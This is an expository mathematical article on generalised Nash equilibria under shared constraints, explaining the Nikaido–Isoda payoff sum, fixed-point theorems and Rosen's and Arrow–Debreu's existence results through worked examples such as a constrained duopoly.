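# Nash equilibria as fixed points when players share a joint constraint: the Nikaido–Isoda payoff sum and Rosen's existence theorem

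## Games in which one player's choice limits another's

Game theory studies situations in which several people or organisations each make a choice and the result for each depends on what all of them choose. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the standard theory, each player has a set of options that the others' choices do not affect.

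That last assumption often fails. Firms that send electricity over one transmission line must together stay within its capacity, so the more one firm sends, the less the others can send. A game of this kind is called a generalised Nash equilibrium problem. To prove that such a game has an equilibrium, mathematicians usually write equilibria as fixed points, which are points that a suitable rule sends to themselves. Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, supplied a useful function for this, which adds up the payoffs of all the players. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, used a sum of the same kind to prove that equilibria exist under shared constraints. The fixed points in Rosen's proof are exactly the equilibria when every player has a fixed set of options, but they may be only some of the equilibria when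 the players share a constraint.

Shared constraints arise in many fields. Krawczyk (2006), in *Numerical solutions to coupled-constraint (or generalised Nash) equilibrium problems*, lists electricity generation with limited transmission capacity, pollution control, and internet switches with limited buffers. If a climate agreement caps a group of countries' total emissions at e, country i can emit any amount in the interval [0, e − e_-i], where e_-i is the total emitted by the others (Braouezec and Kiani, 2021, *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*). Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallee (2008), in *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth*, model two regions of one country that differ in energy efficiency and share a national pollution standard.

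The limit can take forms other than a cap on a sum. For example, companies that feed gas into a network must together keep the pressure at every point below the pipes' maximum rating. Blagojević and Schütte (2025) note in *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* that the limit in this case becomes a condition on the solutions of certain partial differential equations.

### Players, feasible profiles and equilibrium

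The game has n players, numbered 1 to n. Player i picks a strategy x_i, which may be a single number, such as a quantity of gas, or a list of numbers. A strategy profile x = (x_1, ..., x_n) contains one strategy per player. The symbol x_-i stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, so (x_i, x_-i) is the whole profile. Player i wants to maximize the payoff u_i(x_i, x_-i), a number that measures how good the profile is for that player.

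The joint feasible set R consists of the strategy profiles that are possible or permissible for the players together. R is a product set if each player's options do not depend on what the others choose, and a coupled set if they do. In a two-player game with a product set, combining player 1's strategy from one feasible profile with player 2's strategy from another always gives a feasible profile. With a coupled set, some of these combinations are infeasible. For example, a line may have room for either firm at full load while the other is idle, but not for both at full load.

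The options open to player i when the others play x_-i form the section of R at x_-i:

R_i(x_-i) = all y_i such that (y_i, x_-i) is in R.

A profile x is a generalised Nash equilibrium, or "equilibrium" for short, if x lies in R and, for every player i,

u_i(x_i, x_-i) ≥ u_i(y_i, x_-i) for every y_i in R_i(x_-i).

If R is a product set, the sections never change, and this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. If R is coupled, the condition ignores any move that would take the profile outside R. A firm that wants more capacity when none is free therefore has no profitable move. The condition also ignores simultaneous moves by two players, even if both would gain. The definition does not describe how the players arrive at x. Blagojević and Schütte observe that the model has no notion of time, and that such a profile is called an "equilibrium" because no single player has a reason to leave it.

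A constraint can depend on other people's choices without being shared. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) gives the example of a consumer who can buy only what their income covers at current prices. Other agents' choices determine those prices, but the budget restricts only the consumer. In a game with a shared constraint, by contrast, every player's section comes from the same set R, and every player must keep the whole profile inside it.

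Whether limits are individual or shared can affect which profiles are equilibria. Braouezec and Kiani start from games in which each player has an individual limit, then suppose that everyone agrees to respect everyone else's limit too. Each player then has the same moves as before or fewer, so no one gains a reason to leave an existing equilibrium, and all the old equilibria remain equilibria. New ones can appear because the agreement may rule out the move that a player would have made to leave a profile. Some games have no equilibrium under individual limits but at least one under the shared limit.

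### An example with two players

Let two players choose numbers x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Their payoffs are

u_1 = −(x1 − 1)² and u_2 = −(x2 − 1/2)².

Player 1 wants x1 to be 1, player 2 wants x2 to be 1/2, and each loses the square of the distance from their target. Neither player's payoff depends on the other's number, so they affect each other only through the constraint. Their targets add up to 3/2, which is more than the constraint allows.

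With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, R is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), including the sloping edge where x1 + x2 = 1. A section is a horizontal or vertical cut through the triangle. The horizontal cut at x2 = 0.3 runs from 0 to 0.7, so R_1(0.3) = [0, 0.7]. The vertical cut at x1 = 0.8 runs from 0 to 0.2, so R_2(0.8) = [0, 0.2]. The set is coupled, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible but (1, 1) is not.

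Now take each player in turn.

- Player 1's payoff rises all the way up to x1 = 1, so player 1 always takes everything that is left, x1 = 1 − x2. Every equilibrium therefore lies on the sloping edge and has the form (α, 1 − α).
- Player 2 wants 1/2 and takes it if there is room. If there is not, player 2 takes whatever is left, 1 − x1. The best choice is the smaller of 1/2 and 1 − x1.

At (α, 1 − α), player 2 is already making the best choice exactly when 1 − α is no larger than 1/2, that is, when α is at least 1/2. The equilibria are therefore the points

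(α, 1 − α) with 1/2 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The equilibria fill the lower half of the sloping edge, from (1/2, 1/2) down to (1, 0). The point (0.3, 0.7) is on the edge but is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would cut back from 0.7 to 0.5. The point (0.4, 0.4) is not an equilibrium either, because the constraint leaves player 1 room to move up to 0.6, and player 1 would do so.

Without the shared constraint, the only equilibrium on the full square is (1, 1/2), where both players hit their targets. The constraint replaces that point with a line segment of equilibria. At (1/2, 1/2) the payoffs are −1/4 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, and at (1, 0) they are reversed. Moving along the segment helps one player and hurts the other, and the definition of equilibrium does not favor any of these points over the others.

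### Convex sets, compact sets and concave payoffs

Existence theorems require conditions on R and on the payoffs. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The triangle is convex, and so is every section of a convex set, but a set can have only convex sections without being convex. For example, suppose two users share a channel that only one can use at a time, so that R consists of the pairs in the unit square with at least one zero. Each section is either the interval [0, 1] or the single point 0, and both are convex. But R contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) without their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), so R is not convex.

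A set in ordinary finite-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded, meaning that it fits inside some ball, and closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. A continuous payoff reaches its maximum on any non-empty compact set, so a player with such a section has a best choice. Without compactness, there may be no best choice. In what Blagojević and Schütte call the Bigger Number Game, two players each name a natural number. The player with the larger number gets 1 and the other gets 0, while a tie gives each player 1/2. A player who is not ahead can always gain by naming a bigger number, so no pair is an equilibrium. If the numbers are capped at any N, both players naming N is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by naming a smaller number.

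A function f is concave if, for any two points y and z and any t between 0 and 1,

f(ty + (1 − t)z) ≥ t f(y) + (1 − t) f(z).

The graph of a concave function never falls below the line segment between any two of its points. Both payoffs in the two-player example are concave, since each is a parabola that opens downwards. If two strategies in a convex section are both best, concavity makes every weighted average of them at least as good, and so also best. The best strategies therefore form a convex set. For this argument, u_i need only be concave in player i's own strategy, with the others' strategies fixed. The payoff x1·x2 is linear in x1 for each fixed x2, and so concave in x1, although it is not concave in the two variables together.

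### Correspondences and fixed points

A player may have several equally good choices, so a rule that assigns best choices to profiles may have to assign more than one point. A correspondence F assigns a set of points F(x) to each point x. A fixed point of F is a point x that belongs to F(x). For an ordinary function f, which assigns a single point to each x, this condition becomes f(x) = x.

For a set-valued map F, the counterpart of continuity is a closed graph. F has a closed graph if, whenever points x^k converge to x and points y^k in F(x^k) converge to y, the limit y belongs to F(x). When F(x) is the set of best choices in situation x, this means that if a sequence of situations converges and the best choices made in them also converge, the limiting choice is best in the limiting situation.

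**Brouwer's theorem.** Let S be a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space. Every continuous function from S to S has a fixed point.

**Kakutani's theorem.** Let S be such a set, and let F be a correspondence that assigns to each point of S a non-empty convex subset of S. If F has a closed graph, F has a fixed point.

Brouwer's theorem is the special case of Kakutani's in which every F(x) is a single point. According to Debreu (1975), John von Neumann proved the underlying lemma in 1937 for a model of economic growth, and Shizuo Kakutani reformulated it in 1941. Debreu calls the result "the most powerful tool for proofs of existence in economics".

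Each hypothesis excludes a particular way of having no fixed point. The conditions on S, and the condition that the values stay inside S, already matter for ordinary functions:

| Hypothesis | A function without it | Why it has no fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| S is bounded | f(x) = x + 1 on the whole real line | Every point moves one step to the right |
| S is closed | f(x) = x/2 for 0 < x ≤ 1 | Only 0 could stay in place, and 0 is not in S |
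| S is convex | A quarter turn of a circle's rim | Every point of the rim moves |
| Values stay in S | f(x) = x + 2 on [0, 1] | Every value falls outside S |

The values must also be non-empty. A correspondence on [0, 1] that assigns the point 1 to every x ≤ 1/3 and the empty set to every larger x has a closed graph but no fixed point.

The two remaining conditions, convex values and a closed graph, matter when F jumps. Let F(x) be the single point 1 for x below 1/2 and the single point 0 for x above 1/2. No x on either side is a fixed point, so F has a fixed point only if F(1/2) contains 1/2. If F(1/2) contains only 0, all the values are convex but the graph is not closed, because the points (x, 1) with x below 1/2 approach (1/2, 1), which is not in the graph. If F(1/2) contains only 0 and 1, the graph is closed but F(1/2) is not convex. F has no fixed point in either case. If F(1/2) is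 the whole interval from 0 to 1, both conditions hold and 1/2 is a fixed point. Kakutani's theorem can therefore apply even when the best choice switches suddenly, provided that every choice in between is also a best choice at the switch.

Neither theorem gives the number of fixed points or their locations. For example, the identity function on S satisfies all of Brouwer's conditions, and every point of S is a fixed point of it.

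### From Nash to Rosen

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used Kakutani's theorem, at David Gale's suggestion, to prove that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Nash's joint feasible set was a product, so no player's choice limited another's. In 1952 Gérard Debreu let each agent's options depend on the actions of the others and proved that an equilibrium exists under suitable conditions in this wider class. Arrow and Debreu called such a model an "abstract economy" and used it in 1954 to show that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. Nikaidô and Isoda's paper on ordinary non-cooperative games, submitted in October 1953, appeared in December 1955. In 1965 Rosen proved that an equilibrium exists for any non-empty, compact, convex joint feasible set if each player's payoff is continuous and is concave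 in that player's own strategy. Braouezec and Kiani point out that Rosen did not use the term "shared constraint". Later authors also use the term "coupled constraints", and *A note on coupled constraint Nash games* (2022) gives the current name for Rosen's class, the jointly convex generalised Nash equilibrium problem.

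## The product case: best responses and the payoff sum have the same fixed points

On a product set, each player i has a fixed set of options R_i, and R is the product R_1 × ... × R_n. Nash's existence proof uses each player's best responses, while Nikaidô and Isoda used the payoff sum. Both methods find the same profiles, and the argument for this relies on R being a product.

### Equilibria as fixed points of best responses

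A best response of player i to x_-i is a strategy in R_i that gives player i the highest possible payoff while the others play x_-i. Let B_i(x_-i) be the set of all such strategies. The best-response correspondence B puts these sets together:

B(x) = B_1(x_-1) × ... × B_n(x_-n).

A profile y belongs to B(x) if every y_i is a best response to x_-i, the other players' strategies in x. A profile x is an equilibrium if every x_i is a best response to x_-i, that is, if x belongs to B(x). The equilibria are therefore exactly the fixed points of B. In the 1950 note, Nash says that y "counters" x when y is in B(x), so an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

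In Nash's finite games, each payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. The argument also works when every R_i is non-empty, compact and convex, and every payoff is continuous and is concave in the player's own strategy. R is then compact and convex. Each player's set of best responses is non-empty and convex, and so is the product of these sets, B(x).

To check that B has a closed graph, suppose x^k converges to x, y^k converges to y, and y^k is in B(x^k) for every k. Then u_i(y_i^k, x_-i^k) ≥ u_i(z_i, x_-i^k) for every z_i in R_i. The inequality holds in the limit by continuity, so y_i is a best response to x_-i.

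Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point of B. The closed-graph step can compare y_i^k with the same alternative z_i for every k because player i can choose z_i whatever the others do.

As an example, let two firms sell the same product. Firm i chooses a quantity q_i between 0 and 1, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 − q1 − q2, so firm i's profit is

u_i = q_i(1 − q1 − q2).

For a given q2, firm 1's profit is a parabola in q1 that peaks at (1 − q2)/2. Likewise, firm 2's best response is (1 − q1)/2. A fixed point must satisfy q1 = (1 − q2)/2 and q2 = (1 − q1)/2, and the only solution is (1/3, 1/3). The price there is 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

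Other games have several fixed points. *Teoria dei giochi*, a set of lecture slides from Pisa for 2024/25, has an example on the unit square with u_1 = −x1² + 2x1x2 and u_2 = −x2² + 3x1x2. Player 1's best response is x1 = x2, and player 2's is x2 = min(3x1/2, 1). Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria, even though each player has exactly one best response to each choice by the other.

### The payoff sum

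Finding B(x) means solving n maximisation problems, one for each player. The payoff sum combines them into one. For two profiles x and y, let

ρ(x,y) = u_1(y_1, x_-1) + ... + u_n(y_n, x_-n).

The term for player i is the payoff that player i would get by moving alone from x_i to y_i. Subtracting the payoffs at x gives the Nikaido–Isoda function:

Ψ(x,y) = ρ(x,y) − ρ(x,x).

Ψ(x,y) is the sum over players of u_i(y_i, x_-i) − u_i(x_i, x_-i), the players' total gain when each moves alone from x_i to y_i. For a given x, the subtracted term ρ(x,x) does not depend on y, so the same profiles y maximise ρ(x,·) and Ψ(x,·).

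*A Regularized Nikaido-Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (2026) notes that some authors call the Nikaido–Isoda function the Ky Fan function. Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, give each player a cost to minimise, so they reverse the signs and subtract the cost after the move from the cost before it. A positive term still means that the player would benefit from the move.

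Ψ(x,y) adds up the gains each player would get by switching alone from its part of x to its part of y. Marrinan and colleagues warn against misreading it as the change in total payoff when everyone moves from x to y. In the duopoly, the two numbers have opposite signs. At (1/4, 1/4) the price is 1/2 and each firm earns 1/8. If one firm alone raises its output to its best response, 3/8, the price falls to 3/8 and that firm earns 9/64, a gain of 1/64. With x = (1/4, 1/4) and y = (3/8, 3/8), Ψ(x,y) is therefore 1/64 + 1/64 = 1/32. But if both firms move to 3/8, the price falls to 1/4 and each earns only 3/32, so their total payoff falls by 1/16.

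### Why the maximisation splits

On a product set, the profiles y in R that maximise ρ(x,·) are exactly the members of B(x). The proof has two halves.

Suppose first that y is in B(x), and let z be any other profile in R. Each y_i is a best response, so u_i(y_i, x_-i) ≥ u_i(z_i, x_-i) for every player i. Adding these inequalities gives ρ(x,y) ≥ ρ(x,z), so y maximises the sum.

Now suppose that y is in R but not in B(x). Then some player j has a strategy z_j in R_j with u_j(z_j, x_-j) > u_j(y_j, x_-j). Since R is a product, replacing only y_j by z_j gives a profile that is still in R. Only player j's term in the sum changes, and it increases, so y was not a maximiser.

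The second half fails if changing y_j affects the other players' terms. This happens in the sum of the payoffs when everyone plays y, u_1(y) + ... + u_n(y). In the duopoly this sum is total profit, (y1 + y2)(1 − y1 − y2), which is largest when total output is 1/2. The firms could maximise it by choosing (1/4, 1/4), but each would then like to produce more. In ρ(x,y), by contrast, firm 1's new output does not lower the price at which firm 2 sells, because firm 2's term still contains firm 1's old output.

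The second half also fails if the new profile can fall outside the feasible set. For example, each term of the sum y1 + y2 depends on only one variable. Over the unit square, maximising y1 and y2 separately gives the maximum of the sum, which is 2. Over the triangle where y1 + y2 ≤ 1, each variable can still reach 1 when the other is 0, but the maximum of the sum is only 1. Every point on the sloping edge attains this maximum, and except at the edge's two endpoints, neither variable equals 1.

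On a product set, we can add the players' payoffs without a common unit. If positive weights r_1, ..., r_n multiply the payoffs, each player's term keeps the same maximisers, so the same proof works. For example, measuring one firm's profit in euros and the other's in cents changes the value of ρ but not the profiles that maximise it.

Blagojević and Schütte prove that the maximisers are the best responses in a more general setting, where each player's options may depend on the others' choices but y ranges over the product of the options available at x. They write that they know of no earlier source for this result. Marchi had already proved the part about fixed points in *Another Note on Simple Stable Points in Topological Linear Spaces*, namely that on a product set, x is an equilibrium exactly when ρ(x,x) is the maximum of ρ(x,·). Marchi's lemma also covers games in which each player expects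 certain others to choose whatever is worst for that player.

Because the two correspondences coincide, one can apply a fixed-point theorem to the maximisers of the sum. *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games* (2022) does this for players who minimise costs, using a version of Kakutani's theorem that Fan and Glicksberg independently extended to infinite-dimensional spaces. On a product set, this is Nash's proof in different notation. The payoff sum is more useful as a numerical test for equilibrium and in a proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem.

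### The gap

The gap at x is the largest total of separate gains:

V(x) = the maximum of Ψ(x,y) over y in R.

When R is a product set, it equals the product of its sections at any x in R, so y can range over either one. The maximisation then splits by player, and V(x) is the sum of the largest gains that each player could make alone. None of these gains is negative, because each player can stay at x_i. V(x) is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when no player can gain by changing strategy alone, which means that x is an equilibrium.

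In the duopoly, firm 1's largest gain works out as the square of the distance between q1 and firm 1's best response. The gap is

V(q1, q2) = (q1 − (1 − q2)/2)² + (q2 − (1 − q1)/2)².

Some values are:

| Outputs (q1, q2) | Firm 1's largest gain | Firm 2's largest gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/4) | 1/64 | 0 | 1/64 |
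| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

At (1/2, 1/4), firm 2 is already making its best response. The gap is still positive, because firm 1 would rather produce 3/8.

The test does not require concave or continuous payoffs. If a player has no best response, we can define V(x) as the least upper bound of the gains, and the reasoning is the same. In the Bigger Number Game, which has no equilibrium, the gap is 1 at every pair of numbers. If the numbers differ, the loser can gain 1 and the winner can gain nothing. If they are equal, each player can gain 1/2.

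If V(x) = ε, no player can gain more than ε by moving alone. Conversely, if no player can gain more than ε alone, V(x) is at most nε. But a small gap does not show that x is near an equilibrium. For example, if a player chooses a number x1 between 0 and 1 and has payoff −x1²/1000, the best choice is 0, yet choosing 1 adds only 1/1000 to the gap. Since the equilibria are the points where V is smallest, a computer can also search for them by minimising V.

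### The Nikaido–Isoda lemma

A profile x has zero gap exactly when ρ(x,·) is largest at y = x. Marchi states the result of Nikaidô and Isoda that guarantees such an x, and reproduces their method of proof. The result is as follows, with x as the current profile and y as the profile of moves.

**Nikaido–Isoda lemma.** Let S be a non-empty, compact, convex set, and let ρ be a real-valued function on S × S. Suppose that ρ(x,y) is continuous in x for each fixed y and concave in y for each fixed x, and that ρ(x,x) is continuous in x. Then S contains a point x* such that ρ(x*,x*) ≥ ρ(x*,y) for every y in S.

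The proof assumes that no such point exists and derives a contradiction.

1. **Every point has an improvement.** If the lemma is false, then for each x in S there is some y in S with ρ(x,y) > ρ(x,x). Call such a y an improvement on x.

2. **Finitely many improvements are enough.** For each y, let U_y be the set of points x on which y is an improvement. The difference ρ(x,y) − ρ(x,x) is continuous in x, so if it is positive at some x, it is also positive at all points of S close enough to x. This makes U_y an open subset of S. The sets U_y together cover S. A compact set has the property that finitely many sets from any open cover already cover it, so there is a finite list y^1, ..., y^m that contains an improvement on every x in S.

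3. **Average the improvements.** For each y^k on the list, let p_k(x) be ρ(x,y^k) − ρ(x,x) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Let p(x) be the sum p_1(x) + ... + p_m(x). It is positive everywhere, since at least one y^k is an improvement on x. Now define

   f(x) = [p_1(x)y^1 + ... + p_m(x)y^m] / p(x).

This is a weighted average of the points on the list that improve on x, with more weight on those that improve more.

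4. **Apply Brouwer's theorem.** Let C be the set of all weighted averages of y^1, ..., y^m. It is compact and convex, and it lies inside S because S is convex. The function f is continuous and sends every point of C into C, so it has a fixed point x* = f(x*).

5. **Reach the contradiction.** The fixed point x* is a weighted average of points y^k that are all improvements on it, so ρ(x*,y^k) > ρ(x*,x*) for each of them. By concavity, ρ(x*,x*) is at least the corresponding weighted average of the numbers ρ(x*,y^k). But that average is greater than ρ(x*,x*), so ρ(x*,x*) would have to be greater than itself.

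We apply the lemma to a game on a product set by setting S = R and letting ρ be the payoff sum. Each term u_i(y_i, x_-i) is concave in y_i, so the sum is concave in y. The point x* has zero gap and is therefore an equilibrium.

Both ingredients of the proof, the averaging and Brouwer's theorem, had appeared shortly before. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) replaced the 1950 argument for finite games with one that uses Brouwer's theorem directly. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to a player's pure strategies. Nash adds weight to each pure strategy that would do better than the current mixture, in proportion to the gain, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. At least one pure strategy in use does no better than the mixture, so it receives no extra weight. If any other pure strategy received extra weight, rescaling would lower the probability of this one. At a fixed point no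 probability changes, so no player can gain by switching to a pure strategy, and the profile is an equilibrium.

Nikaido (1954), in *On von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, combined this kind of averaging with a finite cover. The paper concerns games in which one player wants to maximize a payoff K(x,y) and the other wants to minimize it. The journal received it in January 1953, nine months before the note with Isoda. Let λ be the largest payoff the first player can guarantee, and μ the lowest ceiling the second can impose. For any small ε > 0, finite covers give each player a finite list of strategies, and Brouwer's theorem gives a pair of averages at which K is above μ − ε and below λ + ε. Hence μ < λ + 2ε for every ε. Since λ cannot exceed μ, the two are equal.

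### How much continuity the lemma needs

Kakutani's theorem requires the best-response map to have a closed graph. The usual argument for this follows a sequence in which both the profile x^k and the responses y^k change, so it assumes that each payoff is jointly continuous in all strategies. In the proof of the lemma, x varies while the points y^1, ..., y^m stay fixed. Both arguments of ρ vary only in ρ(x,x), which is the players' total payoff at x.

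For a game on a product set, Marchi's version of the existence theorem accordingly asks for less than the continuity of every payoff. Besides concavity in the player's own strategy, it has two requirements:

- For each fixed strategy of player i, u_i is continuous in the strategies of the others.
- The total payoff u_1 + ... + u_n is continuous in the whole profile.

A game can satisfy both conditions even if an individual payoff is discontinuous, as long as the discontinuities cancel in the total. Nikaido gives an infinite-dimensional example in which each player chooses an infinite list of numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. Player 1 receives the inner product x·y = x1y1 + x2y2 + ..., where subscripts number the entries of each list, and player 2 receives its negative. A sequence of lists converges if it converges in each entry. Under this convergence, the set of lists is compact,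 and x·y is continuous in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x. The total payoff is continuous because it is always 0.

The graph of best responses is nevertheless not closed. Let player 2's list y^k have 1/2 in the first entry, 1/2 in entry k + 1, and zeros elsewhere. Player 1's best response x^k has 1/√2 in the same two entries. As k grows, the second non-zero entry moves down the list, so y^k converges to (1/2, 0, 0, ...) and x^k converges to (1/√2, 0, 0, ...). But the best response to (1/2, 0, 0, ...) is (1, 0, 0, ...). Kakutani's argument therefore fails, but the lemma still applies. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the list of zeros.

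When strategies are finite-dimensional, the weaker requirements imply the stronger one. In this case, concavity prevents a player's payoffs along a convergent sequence of profiles from approaching a value above the payoff at the limit. They cannot approach a value below it either, because the total is continuous, so some other player's payoffs would have to approach a value above that player's payoff at the limit. For games such as the duopoly, the lemma therefore gives a different proof but does not cover more payoff functions.

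*Teoria dei giochi* credits Nikaido and Isoda with a theorem that has different continuity conditions. Each payoff may jump up at a profile but not down, and it may not jump up when only the others' strategies change. For instance, player 1 may receive a bonus for choosing exactly 0. Every set of best responses must also be convex. These conditions give best responses a closed graph, so Kakutani's theorem applies, but they exclude Nikaido's example.

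The lemma does not involve players or require S to be a product. It provides a point x* on any compact convex set, including the square and coupled sets such as the triangle x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The product structure was needed only to show that the profiles maximising the payoff sum are the players' best responses.

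## Best responses when the options depend on the others' choices

There are two ways to extend the existence argument to a coupled set R. The first keeps the best-response correspondence B and lets each player optimise over the section of R that the others' choices leave open. Every equilibrium is still a fixed point of B, but it is harder to prove that a fixed point exists. The second, which Rosen used, maximises the payoff sum over all of R.

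### The fixed points of B are still the equilibria

Let B_i(x_-i) now be the set of strategies that maximise player i's payoff over the section R_i(x_-i) when the others play x_-i. As before, B(x) is the product of these sets.

A profile x belongs to B(x) exactly when every x_i is a best choice from player i's section at x. Each x_i then lies in R_i(x_-i), so x is in R. The fixed points of B are therefore exactly the equilibria, whether or not R is coupled.

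In the two-player example, player 1 takes all the room that is left and player 2 takes 1/2 if there is room for it, so

B(x1, x2) = (1 − x2, the smaller of 1/2 and 1 − x1).

The fixed points of the best-response map are the game's equilibria, which form the segment of the line x1 + x2 = 1 from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0).

The gap also carries over if y ranges over the right set. For x in R, let

P(x) = R_1(x_-1) × ... × R_n(x_-n)

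be the product of the sections at x, and let W(x) be the maximum of Ψ(x,y) over y in P(x). For each fixed x, P(x) is a product set, and since x is in R, each player can stay at x_i. Like V(x) on a product set, W(x) is therefore the sum of the players' largest separate gains and is zero exactly when x is an equilibrium. Blagojević and Schütte prove this under the assumption that a player's options do not depend on that player's own strategy. Sections always satisfy the assumption, and the argument here does not use it.

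At (1/2, 1/4), player 1 could gain 3/16 by moving to 3/4 and player 2 could gain 1/16 by moving to 1/2, so W is 1/4. At the equilibrium (3/4, 1/4), W is 0. The test is valid only for points in R. At the infeasible point (0.4, 0.61), player 1 would have to move to 0.39 and lose 0.0121, while player 2 would gain 0.0121 by moving to 1/2. These changes cancel, so W is 0 even though the point is not an equilibrium.

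### B can leave R, and sections can be empty

Kakutani's theorem applies to B on R only if B(x) lies inside R for every x in R. In the example, B sends the feasible point (1/2, 1/4) to (3/4, 1/2), whose sum is 5/4. Each player's move is feasible if the other stays put, but the two moves together exceed the limit. Applying B again gives (1/2, 1/4), so players who always moved at the same time would alternate between these two profiles forever.

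Two moves that are each allowed alone can also break a joint constraint when the constraint is a lower limit. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón and Cotrina, 2023) uses the set of pairs of positive numbers whose product is at least 1. From (2, 2), either player alone can go down to 3/4, since the product is then 3/2. If both do so, the product is 9/16, which is below the limit.

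One remedy is to look for the fixed point in a larger set. Let K_i be the set of strategies that player i uses in some profile of R, and let K be the product K_1 × ... × K_n. In the example, K is the unit square, and B is a continuous function from the square to itself. Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point in the square, and this point lies in R because every fixed point of B does.

With two players, every section is non-empty on K, since each strategy in K_2 appears in R together with some strategy of player 1. With three players, a section can be empty. Suppose three firms share a line of capacity 1 and each wants to send as much as possible. From (0, 0, 0), B leads to (1, 1, 1), where any two firms already send 2 units in total, so the third has no feasible amount to send. All three sections are therefore empty, and B(1, 1, 1) is undefined.

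If R is convex, there is another remedy that works for any number of players: move only part of the way towards the best responses. For x in R and y in P(x),

(1 − 1/n)x + (1/n)y = the average of the n profiles (y_i, x_-i).

Each profile on the right is in R, because only player i has moved and y_i is in that player's section. Their average is in R by convexity. Calderón and Cotrina use this identity in a proof about unbounded sets, but it also gives a correspondence from R to itself:

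F(x) = all points (1 − 1/n)x + (1/n)y with y in B(x).

F has the same fixed points as B, since x = (1 − 1/n)x + (1/n)y holds only if y = x. From (1/2, 1/4), F moves halfway to (3/4, 1/2) and reaches the equilibrium (5/8, 3/8). F uses sections only at points of R, where they are never empty. Kakutani's theorem applied to F therefore gives an equilibrium if R is compact and convex, the payoffs are continuous and are concave in each player's own strategy, and B has a closed graph on R.

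### Sections can change abruptly

On a product set, B has a closed graph because a player can compare each best response with the same fixed alternative z_i. When the sections vary with the others' choices, however, z_i may be available at the limit profile but not at any of the profiles converging to it.

For example, let player 2 choose a point (a, b) of the unit disc and let player 1 choose a height z. Let R be the smallest convex set that contains the disc at height 0 and the point (1, 0, 1). It looks like a tilted cone whose tip is directly above the point (1, 0) on the disc's rim.

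To find player 1's section at (a, b), note that every point of R at height z below 1 is a mixture with weight z on the tip and weight 1 − z on some point of the disc. That point is ((a − z)/(1 − z), b/(1 − z)), and it lies in the disc if

(a − z)² + b² ≤ (1 − z)².

For a < 1, this simplifies to

z ≤ h(a, b) = (1 − a² − b²) / (2(1 − a)).

Player 1's section is the interval from 0 to h(a, b). On the rim, where a² + b² = 1, h is 0 and the section is {0}, except at (1, 0), which is directly below the tip and has the section [0, 1].

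Now suppose player 1's payoff is u_1 = z. Player 2's points (cos(1/k), sin(1/k)) move along the rim towards (1, 0) as k grows. Player 1's best response is 0 at each of these points but 1 at (1, 0), so the graph of B is not closed, even though R is compact and convex and the payoff is linear. The graph of F is not closed either.

This game can still have equilibria. Suppose player 2 wants b to be as large as possible. At height z, player 2's section is the disc with centre (z, 0) and radius 1 − z, so the best choice is (z, 1 − z). The greatest height above that point is h(z, 1 − z) = z, so player 1 has no reason to change z either. Every profile (z, 1 − z, z) with z between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. The proof through best responses fails for this game, but Rosen's theorem still covers it because the theorem's proof maximises the payoff sum over R, a fixed set.

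Calderón and Cotrina give nearly the same example, with half a disc instead of a full one, to show that Rosen's theorem does not follow directly from the result of Arrow and Debreu. They also prove that if R is compact and convex, such a jump cannot occur in a game with two players who each choose one number. Suppose player 2's strategies x2^k converge to x2, and x1 is in player 1's section at x2. Each x2^k is a mixture of x2 and an endpoint of player 2's interval. Mixing x1 in the same proportions with a strategy feasible at that endpoint gives a strategy feasible at x2^k. These mixtures converge to x1 because the weight on the endpoint shrinks to zero.

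Ponstein is credited with showing that Arrow and Debreu's result is enough when R is a convex polyhedron, a set bounded by finitely many flat faces. A linear capacity limit gives such a set. The disc example needs both a curved boundary and a player whose choice has two coordinates.

### The theorems of Debreu and of Arrow and Debreu

Debreu's theorem in *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952) covers constraints that need not come from one shared set. So does Arrow and Debreu's 1954 lemma, a special case with simpler hypotheses. Player i has a set K_i of conceivable strategies but must choose from a subset A_i(x_-i) that depends on the other players' strategies x_-i. In a game with a shared constraint, A_i(x_-i) is the section R_i(x_-i).

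**Arrow–Debreu lemma.** An equilibrium exists if, for every player i:

- K_i is non-empty, compact and convex.
- u_i is continuous in the whole profile and quasi-concave in player i's own strategy.
- A_i(x_-i) is non-empty and convex for every x_-i that the others could choose from their sets K_j.
- A_i has a closed graph and is lower semicontinuous.

A payoff is quasi-concave if a mixture of two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two. Every concave payoff is quasi-concave, and quasi-concavity is enough to make the set of best responses convex. A_i is lower semicontinuous if, whenever profiles x_-i^k converge to x_-i and z_i is in A_i(x_-i), there are strategies z_i^k in A_i(x_-i^k) that converge to z_i. Arrow and Debreu called such a correspondence "continuous", but today the word usually means that the correspondence also has a closed graph.

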